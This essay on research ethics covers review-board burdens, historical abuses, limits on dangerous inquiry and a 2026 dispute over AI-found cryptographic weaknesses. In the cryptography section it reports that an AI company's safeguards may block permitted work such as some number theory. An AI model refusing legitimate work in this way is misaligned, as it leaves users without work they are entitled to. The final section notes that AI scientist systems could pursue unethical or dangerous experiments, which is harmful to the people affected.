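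It is hard to see how the same observational study could need no review at one clinic and be too dangerous at another, though boards may have good local reasons to differ, for example if one hospital's patients are unusually vulnerable. If the study was dangerous, 42 sites failed to protect their patients. More likely, it was nearly harmless and most of those hours were spent without protecting anyone.

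Canadian researchers had a similar experience with a study that collected only anonymised data from hospital charts. *Ethics review as a component of institutional approval* reports that ten boards had only minor comments, yet the duplicated work caused significant delays before all 16 sites approved the study.

Members' politics can also affect decisions. Stephen Ceci, Douglas Peters and Jonathan Plotkin (1985), in *Human Subjects Review, Personal Values, and the Regulation of Social Science Research*, sent made-up proposals to 157 university boards. The proposals treated their subjects the same way, but some concerned politically sensitive topics such as discrimination. Boards were about twice as likely to reject the sensitive ones, and the main reason they gave was the political impact the findings might have. Under federal rules, boards were already not supposed to count such effects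 as research risks. The experiment is forty years old, so today's boards may behave differently, but it shows that a committee set up to protect subjects can end up blocking research because of what it might find.

Since 2020, American institutions running a federally funded study together have generally had to use a single board. This removes much of the duplication, but if that board makes a mistake, no second board will catch it.

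### How long does review take?

*Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* reports that applications in New South Wales, Australia, took 77 days in 2012. The committee had the application for about 45 of those days, and the researchers had it for the other 32, presumably to make changes. Review still caused some of the delay on the researchers' side, since they had to answer the committee, but the committee isn't at fault when they reply slowly.

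Whether review still delays American trials is in dispute. A critic named Tsan said there was no evidence that it does, but conceded that it might have caused some delay in the past. In reply, *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* cites a large multi-site study in which the median time to approval by a central board was 216 days. That is strong evidence that approval can be slow even with one board. But the count began with a kickoff call, so it probably includes time the researchers spent preparing the application.

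Estimates of the money involved are less reliable. Linderkamp, Papazacharias and colleagues (2026), in *Time and costs of the ethics approval process for retrospective studies*, estimated that an application in Hanover, Germany, to study existing records costs about €162 to €388. They got the number of hours by asking ChatGPT and Gemini rather than by timing the work.

Silberman and Kahn reviewed the wider literature in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* and concluded that the boards do burden research, but that the evidence is too limited to say how much. They made one exception for research at several sites, where separate local reviews are likely to be burdensome.

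### How many lives does delay cost?

Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, argued in 2011 that slow review kills people by delaying better treatments. BioEdge quotes their view that "regulation that does more harm than good is itself unethical". In its simplest form, their proposed method for estimating the deaths multiplies the number of lives a treatment will save each year by the number of years review delays it.

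The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Take a treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year, and the review times from New South Wales:

| Assumptions, each row adding to the last | Expected lives lost |
| --- | --- |
| The treatment reaches patients 77 days late | 2,110 |
| Only the committee's 45 days count | 1,230 |
| Half of that delay reaches patients, because the team does other necessary work while it waits | 620 |
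| The trial has a one in ten chance of finding such a treatment | 62 |

The last row matters because people who estimate lost lives tend to start with a trial that succeeded. A board that asks for another month of changes doesn't know whether it is delaying a great discovery or a useless drug. But 62 expected deaths is still a lot for one delay, and boards review thousands of studies. Critics can therefore show that an unnecessary month does serious harm without using their largest figures.

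Their best-known example is ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments that reported its results in 1988. City Journal's *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs* cites estimates that the more cumbersome American consent process led to 3,600 to 10,000 deaths. The argument is that long consent forms slowed recruitment, which delayed the finding that aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase save lives.

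The estimate assumes that doctors act on results promptly. Joseph Lau and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative Meta-Analysis of Therapeutic Trials for Myocardial Infarction*, combined the trials of intravenous streptokinase and found that the evidence had been statistically significant since 1973. If doctors could overlook this evidence for a decade, a few months' delay in one trial may have mattered less than the estimate implies. But only very large trials persuaded them, so delaying one could be especially harmful. The estimate is probably more convincing for aspirin, because there was much less earlier evidence that it saved lives during a heart attack.

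ISIS-2 also mainly supports simplifying consent, which would not require abolishing boards. *Bureaucracy stifles medical research in Britain* cites a related finding that a lengthy consent process in emergency care can increase deaths by delaying treatment.

In a review of Whitney's book *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), Astral Codex Ten estimates that the stricter system in place since the 1990s prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. Those figures compare strict review with looser review, so we can't infer from them what would happen with no review. They also count only deaths, so they would leave out the benefit of preventing the cancer-cell injections, which killed nobody as far as anyone knows.

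### Should the rules cover interviews?

The historian Zachary Schrag argued in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that regulators designed the ethics review system for medicine and then imposed it on social scientists with little evidence that their work was dangerous. People can leave an interview at any time, unlike an operation. Some interviews should also harm their subjects, such as when a scholar wants to expose a corrupt official. A board that told her to minimise the harm would be protecting the wrong person. A journalist can ask the same questions without anyone's approval.

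But social research can put people at risk. In the 1960s the sociologist Laud Humphreys watched men having sex in public toilets, recorded their licence plates to trace them, and later interviewed some at home in disguise, pretending to conduct a health survey. The men could have lost their jobs, marriages and liberty if they had been exposed. Schrag's argument works for interviews with people who know who is interviewing them, but it doesn't cover Humphreys's study. The current Common Rule is partly in line with Schrag's view, since it excludes oral history and biography that focus on the particular people studied, and exempts many other interviews.

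*Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of ethics boards overreaching. In 2006 Morris wanted to be a subject in his own brain-scanning experiment while his students watched. The board asked how he would "consent himself", and didn't approve the plan until after the semester had ended. A co-author says that the board at Rutgers University regularly tells social scientists not to enrol more people than they had planned. These stories give only the researchers' side and are meant as illustrations, so they can't show how common such decisions are. But it is hard to see whom the question to Morris protected.

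Institutions are partly responsible for this. They can decline to apply the Common Rule to research without federal funding, and Morris and colleagues point out that at least 174 had done so by 2006. Yet the American Association of University Professors reports that most academic institutions adopted the same procedures regardless of who funded the research. Universities could therefore drop much of the review of low-risk social research without waiting for a new law. They may hesitate because they would be blamed if an unreviewed study went wrong, whereas few people notice a study that never took place.

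### What happened before boards

Defenders of ethics review can point to what researchers did without it. At the Willowbrook State School in New York, researchers deliberately infected children with intellectual disabilities with hepatitis. Curran writes that parents who wanted to place a child there found the ordinary units full, then received a letter saying the experimental unit had room. The parents signed consent forms, but the offer put them under pressure that an outsider might have noticed at once.

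Willowbrook is a complicated example because some outsiders did look at the research. Saul Krugman, who led it, later said that several bodies had approved it, including a committee at his university. So a committee is not enough protection if its members accept the researchers' assumptions about which children it is acceptable to infect.

The abuses that Beecher listed have become much rarer in the United States, and boards probably deserve some of the credit. Researchers who know that strangers will read their protocol may never propose the worst studies. But lawsuits, journalists and changing attitudes toward patients also made a difference, and there is no comparison group that had all of these but no boards.

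Low rates of harm also do not settle whether ethics boards protect people. *Quantifying the Risks of Non-Oncology Phase I Research in Healthy Volunteers* (Emanuel et al., 2015) examined 394 early drug trials run by Pfizer. Among 11,028 participants, 0.31% had a serious medical problem and nobody died. These results are reassuring, but the company's own precautions could explain them just as well as the boards' oversight could.

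GAO found that neither OHRP nor the FDA had ever assessed how well boards protect people. It accepted that this would be hard, because no validated measure exists and a board's effect is difficult to separate from that of the researchers, the sponsor and the institution. GAO suggested sending boards mock protocols, which would at least test whether they notice the main ethical problems. It also suggested asking participants whether they feel protected, but people can feel protected when they are not, as the men at Tuskegee might well have.

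Inspectors mostly check whether boards follow the rules. OHRP inspected about seven boards a year between 2010 and 2021, less than 1% of those it oversees, and the FDA carried out about 133 inspections a year. The data used to choose which boards to inspect were also poor. One organisation with eight boards had reported its total number of studies under each one, so it appeared to review eight times as many as it did.

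### Could patients decide for themselves?

*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* argues that patients with deadly diseases should have much more say over whether they may join an experiment. Undark (2024) describes one such patient, Seliger, whose cancer had spread after surgery. He wanted to enrol in a trial and was frustrated that paperwork could delay it. If a board takes three extra months to review a trial, it does not protect a patient who has four months to live.

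But a patient like Seliger also relies on someone to check the trial. He can decide how much risk to accept, but he probably can't tell from a consent form whether the dose is sensible or the laboratory evidence is real. A fast review by people who can judge these things would respect his choice better than no review. So the strongest complaint on behalf of dying patients is about how long boards take.

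### Where boards fail

Some boards can only give advice. The Zurich committee had doubts about the Reddit experiment, but the researchers did not have to follow its recommendations. An American board's refusal is binding, but a sponsor may be able to take the same study to another board. In 2002 the FDA considered requiring sponsors to tell a new board about earlier reviews, then dropped the idea in 2006. Dropping it seems a mistake, because a board would want to know if another had seen a danger.

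Other research never reaches a board because federal rules don't cover it. GAO gives the example of a private organisation funding a test of a new surgical technique. Researchers can also avoid review by going abroad. In 2016 William Halford, an American scientist, and his company Rational Vaccines tested a live herpes vaccine on about 20 people on the Caribbean island of St Kitts without an ethics board's approval. Stricter review at American universities would not have stopped him, and it might make going abroad more attractive to others.

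Boards also approve studies that outsiders condemn, as happened in Guinea-Bissau. In SUPPORT, an American trial from 2005 to 2009, researchers assigned 1,316 very premature babies to a lower or a higher range of blood oxygen. Doctors ordinarily used levels across both ranges. In the lower group, 19.9% died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the higher group. Among survivors, severe eye disease affected 8.6% of the lower group and 17.9% of the higher group.

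Boards at about two dozen hospitals had approved the trial. In 2013 OHRP concluded that the consent forms given to parents had not properly described the risks, which included blindness and death. Many doctors and bioethicists defended the researchers, saying that both oxygen ranges were normal care and that nobody had known which was safer. That was a good reason to run the trial, but it does little to defend the forms, because death and eye disease were the outcomes the researchers had set out to compare. Parents needed to know that the oxygen range their child was assigned might affect the risk of either. In this case the boards largely agreed with one another but still missed the problem with the forms.

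### American oversight in 2025 and 2026

OHRP has lost most of its staff. Public Citizen reported in June 2025 that the office had about ten employees but needed roughly 40, and that the government had disbanded the federal advisory committee on research protections. The office's director, Molly Klote, lost her job in July after six months (Defino, 2025, *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule*). She had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to fund a new employee to study parts of the Common Rule that she thought lacked evidence, including the requirement to use a single board.

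A year later the office still had ten employees and no division directors, according to 27 UNIHTED's *NIH Vigils Newsletter* (2026), which NIH staff publish. The office was responsible for research at 13,000 institutions. The newsletter also reports cuts to free ethics training and delays in reviewing at least one institution where a participant had died.

In 2021 OHRP learned of a suicide in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute. Its investigation uncovered wider failures in how the institute's ethics board reviewed research. The Center for Genetics and Society quotes Lisa Buchanan, who then ran OHRP's compliance division, as saying that the investigation took up 60–70% of the division's time. With so few people left, the office could hardly run two investigations like that at once.

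OHRP was still offering training in spring 2026 and had simplified the form in which institutions promise to follow the rules, according to its *April/May Newsletter* (2026). But it told GAO in December 2025 that staff cuts were slowing its work on choosing which boards to inspect. GAO has marked its recommendation on measuring effectiveness as implemented because HHS and the FDA consulted experts, including an advisory committee that the government has since disbanded. The two agencies adopted no new measure.

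The FDA found that commercial ethics boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. It now intends to inspect each commercial board at least once every five years.

HHS is considering a revision of the Common Rule that could also simplify the review of trivial protocol changes, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. That would answer a reasonable complaint, since a researcher who replaces a scanner with a similar one should not have to wait weeks for permission.

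In another part of the plan that has drawn criticism, HHS intends to change the definition of undue influence, though it had not published a proposal by 20 September, according to Gill's *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026). In June, the department's inspector general asked for comments on whether to create new exceptions to anti-kickback rules for payments to trial participants, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access Payment* (2026). Payment can be fair, because participants give up time and some can't afford to travel to a clinic. But if payments rose and the definition of undue influence narrowed, boards would find it harder to object when a sponsor uses money to recruit poor people into a dangerous trial.

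## Are there questions that should not be investigated at all?

Ethics boards decide how researchers may treat the people they study. They rarely ask whether anyone should answer the question in the first place.

A limit on means restricts how researchers study something, such as by forbidding them to withhold penicillin to learn what syphilis does. A limit on questions restricts what they study, whatever the method, and a limit on publication restricts what findings they share. Consent requirements are limits on means, as are most of the rules a review board enforces. Because the Common Rule leaves long-range effects out of the risks a board weighs, a board could approve a survey that was harmless to its participants even if a government was likely to use the results against other people.

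Limits on research methods are the least controversial. The philosopher Kitcher observes that even people with an almost religious faith in free inquiry accept that some methods are intolerable, because they remember the Nazi doctors and Tuskegee.

In practice, limiting research methods can also close off a question. To find out whether a flu virus could start spreading between mammals, for example, researchers may have to make one that does. Free inquiry is harder to defend when the answer itself does the harm, even if the methods are harmless.

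### The case for free inquiry

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against silencing opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they can't be wrong about it. If the opinion is true, everyone else loses the chance to correct a mistake, and if it is false, they lose practice in defending their own beliefs and come to hold them as prejudices. Mill was writing about discussion, but his reasoning applies at least as well to research, which can produce evidence that neither side had.

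Mill accepted some limits. He thought people should be free to write in a newspaper that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

Another argument is that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be useful or dangerous. A committee looking for dangerous research in 1940 would have left number theory alone. In *A Mathematician's Apology*, published that year, G. H. Hardy took comfort that nobody had found a warlike use for it. Less than forty years later, mathematicians used number theory to build RSA, an encryption method that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and governments began to treat the subject as a national security matter.

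Governments also have a poor record of choosing what to suppress. The Soviet Union effectively banned genetics in 1948 because it conflicted with the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and Soviet biology suffered into the 1960s. This is good evidence that officials suppress research for bad reasons, but weaker evidence that suppression is always a mistake, because we hear about suppressed truths that later came out and can't list the dangerous discoveries that suppression may have prevented.

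Withholding a scientific result may have been useful in one case. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. German physicists later got a misleading result with graphite and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project. The limit applied only to publication, and Fermi's research continued.

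### Kitcher's argument

Kitcher bases his objection to unlimited inquiry on Mill's own values. According to Eigi's *Two Millian Arguments*, Kitcher thinks Mill defended free expression mainly to protect people's freedom to pursue their own idea of a good life. If some research predictably takes that freedom away from people who already have little of it, Mill's reason counts against the research.

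Kitcher made the argument in a 1997 paper and again in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). It concerns research into whether members of a disadvantaged group have less natural ability of some kind and depends on two asymmetries. The political asymmetry is that the group loses a lot if people come to believe it is inferior but gains little if they become more confident that it is not, since equality is already the official view. The epistemic asymmetry is that people accept evidence of inferiority too readily and discount evidence against it.

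Suppose the public thinks there is a 30% chance that such a hypothesis is true, and a study will get the right answer 80% of the time. Readers who handled the evidence correctly would raise their estimate to 63% after a positive result and lower it to 10% after a negative one. If the hypothesis is false, one study in five will still be positive, and these readers' estimate will fall to 20% on average. But if readers accept positive results and ignore negative ones, their estimate will rise to 37% on average, so honest research would spread a false belief.

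This depends on the strength of the bias. If the readers made even half the correct adjustment after a negative result, their average estimate would fall slightly, to 28.5%.

Kitcher concludes that scientists have a duty to refrain from such research. According to a review for the Carnegie Council, he doesn't want the law to forbid it, because a ban would make people suspect that the authorities were hiding an unpleasant truth. In a critical essay, *Why Scholars Won't Research Group Differences*, Mercer says Kitcher also wants universities to discourage the research.

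One reply, which Eigi develops from the work of the philosopher Helen Longino, is that scientists can correct the bias by openly criticising each other's background assumptions. Wray, in *Science, Biases, and the Threat of Global Pessimism*, adds that the scientific community must therefore include people with diverse interests and assumptions. Such diversity would probably improve the research. At Tuskegee, a few black physicians with real authority might have challenged the racial assumptions behind the study. But diversity among scientists does less to correct the epistemic asymmetry among the public, who may read only the headline.

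Aikin and Harbour explain in *The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement* that Kitcher's duty holds whatever the research is likely to find. In a chapter on the ethics of inquiry, Aikin and Talisse argue that his proposal is inadequate, partly because research programmes require people and institutions to commit themselves for many years. They compare this with Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarianism requires people to abandon their deepest projects whenever the calculation of utility changes. They prefer norms for how scientists communicate controversial findings. Cordero, in *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry*, thinks Kitcher's argument fails because some of its key premises are unconvincing.

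A more practical problem is that the duty affects only scientists who take it seriously. If they all leave the field, the remaining studies will come from people who don't share their worry, and fewer experts will be left to find the mistakes.

The duty also has to be narrow. In 2020 American doctors reported that pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels in black patients about three times as often as in white patients. A scientist who avoided all research into racial differences would not have found this, and the device harmed the people Kitcher wants to protect. His argument is most convincing when the answer has no clear use and the harm is easy to predict, and in those cases a scientist has a good reason to study something else.

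### Information hazards

True information can also be dangerous, though Kitcher worries mainly about what people will wrongly believe. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. His categories include data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, and idea hazards, where the general idea is enough to help someone who can work out the details. In an attention hazard, the facts are already public, and the danger comes from pointing out which ones matter.

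In 2001, Australian researchers reported adding a gene for an immune signal to the mousepox virus while trying to control mice by making them infertile. The modified virus unexpectedly killed mice, including some that had been vaccinated. Readers of the report could guess that the same change might make smallpox more dangerous. A limit on which questions scientists may investigate would not have prevented this, because the researchers were studying pest control. After the discovery, only a limit on publication could have kept the idea from spreading.

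Bostrom catalogued such hazards but gave no general rule for dealing with them. The main argument against secrecy is that defenders need the information too. Secrecy also works only until someone else makes the discovery, and officials who may suppress dangerous results can use the same power to suppress embarrassing ones. The case for withholding is therefore strongest when attackers would benefit much more than defenders and the delay gives defenders time to take a specific protective measure.

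Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) why a laboratory should not decide alone whether to publish a dangerous method. If ten laboratories discover the same method, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Giving every laboratory a veto has the opposite problem. If the method is harmless and each of the ten laboratories independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it, but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance that a majority objects. In practice, their mistakes often aren't independent, because scientists in one field tend to share assumptions. In 1969, for example, experts voted almost unanimously to continue the Tuskegee study.

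### Embryos and the 14-day limit

British law forbids researchers to keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears if that is sooner. The primitive streak is a line of cells that marks the body's future axis. After it forms, the embryo can normally no longer split into twins, so some people think an individual begins to exist at this point. A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, and Parliament adopted it in 1990. Warnock later said the exact number mattered less than having a limit in days, because everyone can count days.

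For about thirty years the 14-day rule barely constrained researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for nearly two weeks, then stopped to respect the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed work beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research and called for public discussion and special review. In late 2024 Britain's fertility regulator backed an extension to 28 days, which would need a new law. The United States has no national 14-day law, but since 1996 Congress has refused to fund research that destroys embryos.

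Supporters of a 28-day limit on embryo research chose that number because many miscarriages and birth defects probably start in the third and fourth weeks, and because researchers can study later stages using tissue that women donate after ending a pregnancy.

Whether it is unprincipled to move a limit as soon as it gets in the way depends on the reason for the limit. If an embryo gains a right not to be used once it becomes an individual, the limit holds no matter how much scientists could learn on day 20. But if the limit is a compromise between people who want to protect embryos from conception and people who want better fertility treatment, Parliament can reasonably reconsider it when the likely benefits grow. The Warnock limit was largely a compromise, though people who accepted it because they thought it was permanent still have a fair complaint.

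### More dangerous pathogens

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered H5N1 bird flu and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air. None of the ferrets that caught it through the air died. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin got a similar result with a hybrid virus. Supporters of the research wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. An American advisory board first recommended that journals leave out the details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

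Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01–0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, with an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, an outbreak would happen less than once in billions of years. Estimates this far apart are a poor basis for weighing risks against benefits. But even if the true risk were a hundredth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, the expected toll would be 20 deaths for each year of work, almost all among people who never agreed to take part.

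The US government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014 and allowed them again in 2017 under special review. An executive order of May 2025 ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran. (Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities.) The order suspended other federally funded work of this kind until a new policy was ready. The White House missed its 120-day deadline for writing that policy. For privately funded work, the order directed officials only to develop a strategy.

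This mainly limits which methods researchers can use. They can still study natural strains, or test single viral proteins that can't cause an infection. These methods answer some of the same questions at much lower risk, which makes the dangerous experiments harder to justify.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules have a "handedness", like gloves. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make small mirror-image proteins, which may be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of mirror-image molecules.

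In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that a bacterium built from mirror images of life's normal molecules might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise and digest germs using molecules that fit the normal forms. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect a mirror one, so it might also spread unchecked through soil and water. The scientists thought it would take at least a decade before anyone could build one. They recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria stop unless new evidence shows it is safe, and that funders refuse to support it. Several of them, including Adamala, had themselves been interested in making mirror cells. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee also called for a precautionary moratorium.

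Neither appeal is legally binding. But research is much easier to stop before careers, companies or patients depend on the result. Stopping also means giving up fairly little, because most of the expected medical benefits come from mirror molecules, which can't reproduce.

It is hard to decide how close researchers may come to making a mirror cell. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for assembling proteins, would help chemists make larger drugs, but it would also be a major step toward a living mirror cell. A limit that covers only the final step could leave researchers one short experiment away from making one.

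Publishing the warning risked drawing the attention of people who might misuse the idea, since few had thought of mirror bacteria as a threat. The scientists were probably right to accept that risk. Without the warning, other chemists would have continued toward the same goal without knowing the danger, and there was still time to agree on a limit.

### The dispute over AI and cryptography

Researchers can look for weaknesses in encryption without experimenting on anyone, so ethics boards have little role in overseeing their work. But in December 2026 the US government and AI companies had to consider whether to limit it.

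Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the US government about the weaknesses. They withheld their methods and did not name any algorithms.

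They had been more open about less dangerous results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. Withholding the later results is consistent with publishing these, because the later ones affected systems that people depend on.

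The US government reportedly also wanted to limit which questions researchers investigate. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, cites unnamed sources as saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency. The NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users could do. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

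On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). The agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

#### Should the research slow down?

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts limits on publication but rejects limits on the research. She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, since defenders need time. But she says nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries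 from making them too. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which helps her case because a third could presumably do so too. The internet is also moving to new standards, and it would be much better to find a flaw in them before everyone has switched. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at breaking codes.

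The best argument for a pause is that rivals can steal a discovery as well as make it themselves. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work. Spies can steal a method even if it is never published, so withholding publication protects it less than not developing it. But a pause also gives rivals time to catch up. One of Reuters's sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, the pause may have used up about two-thirds of the lead in this field.

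This argument supports better security more than it supports a general pause. Grubbs (2026) writes in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that the Financial Times reported that the NSA had asked the companies to confine further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. That would reduce the risk of theft while letting some research continue, but it would exclude most independent experts.

Academic cryptographers may be affected anyway. Grubbs, who is one, reports that Anthropic has barred customers from using its models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The company concedes that its safeguards may also block permitted work, including some number theory, but expects them to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on one family of models. Hardly any users are cryptographers, so the percentage could be that low even if the safeguards blocked much of cryptographers' work.

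Withholding the methods seems justified while companies and governments replace the weak cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, though others will take longer. The case for stopping the search is much weaker, because the flaws exist whether or not Americans look for them.

### What makes a stopping point principled?

Science is mostly open-ended inquiry, meaning that its questions are not fixed in advance and it has no built-in end point. Each answer suggests another experiment, so researchers who wait for a natural place to stop may never find one. (A trial's stopping rule is different, because it says when the evidence is strong enough to answer one particular question.)

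A stopping point is principled if the reason for it also explains where it falls and what would justify moving it. The limit on mirror life meets this standard fairly well. The danger comes from a cell that can reproduce, so the limit falls on making one, and good evidence that ordinary defences would work against such a cell could justify lifting the limit. The American rule on pathogens meets the standard less well. It is meant to reduce the risk of a pandemic, but whether it applies depends heavily on who funds the research, which doesn't affect how contagious a virus is.

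By this test, it is principled to withhold a cryptographic attack until people have replaced the weak system, as long as somebody checks whether they have. Permanent security clearances for mathematicians would need a different reason, because the danger from these weaknesses is temporary.

A temporary stop to research can work. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed on safety precautions that let most of the work resume. They later relaxed the precautions as the feared dangers failed to appear. This is a good precedent for a moratorium with conditions for ending it, though it is little help in judging research whose dangers would appear only after a disaster.

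### Who may set the limit?

Researchers understand the technical risks best, but their careers, and sometimes their companies, depend on the research continuing. The call to limit mirror life research is encouraging because some of the people who made it were giving up their own plans. We can't count on researchers to do the same when the work is profitable.

An official agency can have a conflict of interest too. The NSA protects American communications and also breaks other people's codes, so it may want to keep a weakness secret for longer than the public's safety requires. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about the flaws. He thinks the civilian standards agency should speak for the government instead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the opposite view, saying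 on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and who sees the results. Altman is right that a company shouldn't decide alone whether to expose everyone's communications, but that doesn't mean the code-breaking agency should decide for the government.

Kitcher's answer is "well-ordered science", an ideal in which informed public deliberation guides what scientists study and how people apply the results. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Science's Social Responsibility*, the deliberation would also cover moral constraints on investigation. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Science in a Democratic Society* explains that Kitcher wants the public to defer to experts on scientific matters but thinks nobody is an expert on value judgements. For example, a virologist can estimate the chance of a leak but has no special authority to decide what chance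 everyone else should accept.

Public debate is difficult when the details are dangerous. A legislature could still debate in public what kinds of discovery justify secrecy, how long it may last and who reviews it, then let independent experts with access to the details apply those rules. For example, people could decide, without knowing how an attack works, that no agency should be able to keep it secret indefinitely.

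The limit also has to cover everyone who could cause the harm. A national ban on mirror bacteria would do little good if a laboratory in another country released them. Britain can set its own limit on embryo research because other countries' laws don't affect what happens to embryos in Britain.

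## What happens when AI systems choose or run the experiments?

Most of the limits described so far rely partly on researchers who would never propose certain studies. An AI scientist is an AI system that carries out several stages of research, from choosing a question to reporting a result, and it has a researcher's scruples only if its training or instructions supply them. A developer could build one that ranks experiments by scientific merit alone, like the hypothetical person in the earlier argument about purely scientific criteria.

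### How an AI scientist works

The AI Scientist, which wrote the papers in the peer-review test at a 2025 workshop, uses language models at every stage. Yamada and colleagues describe four phases:

1. A person names an area of machine learning. The system proposes hypotheses, each with a reason why it is interesting and a plan for testing it. It then searches a database of published papers and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work.
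2. The system writes code for the experiments and runs it. In the version that starts without a human template, it tries many variants of the code, keeps the best and branches out from there. It first gets a basic version working, then tunes the settings, runs the planned experiments, and finally removes parts of the method one at a time to see which of them matter.
3. It writes a paper from its notes and graphs, and searches the literature over 20 rounds for work to cite.
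4. An automated reviewer writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

The automated reviewer predicts real conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66% on papers too recent to have been in its training data, the same as the human figure.

The system therefore selects mainly for new ideas, working code and good reviews. This is fairly safe while all its experiments run on computers. But Yamada and colleagues expect others to apply the same approach wherever machines can run the experiments or people can run them for the system, and they list unethical or dangerous experiments among the risks.

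### What "open-ended" means for AI

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a particular observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable.

Suppose the observer has seen the first t outputs and tries to predict output number T. Call the expected error of that prediction L(t, T). The outputs are novel if, for any t and T, there is a later output T′ that is harder to predict:

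L(t, T′) > L(t, T)

They are learnable if seeing more outputs always makes a future one easier to predict. So if t′ is later than t, but still before T,

L(t′, T) < L(t, T)

A television showing random static fails the first condition, because once the viewer has learned the static's overall pattern, what follows is no harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random channels stays surprising but fails the second condition, because the viewer learns nothing about the next channel from the earlier ones. AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, meets both. It kept finding moves that surprised expert players, and the experts improved by studying them.

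Whether something is open-ended depends on the observer and the time period. A series of aircraft designs can be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse can't learn from it and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in it. AdA, an AI agent that learned tasks in a simulated world, stopped producing much that was new after about a month of training.

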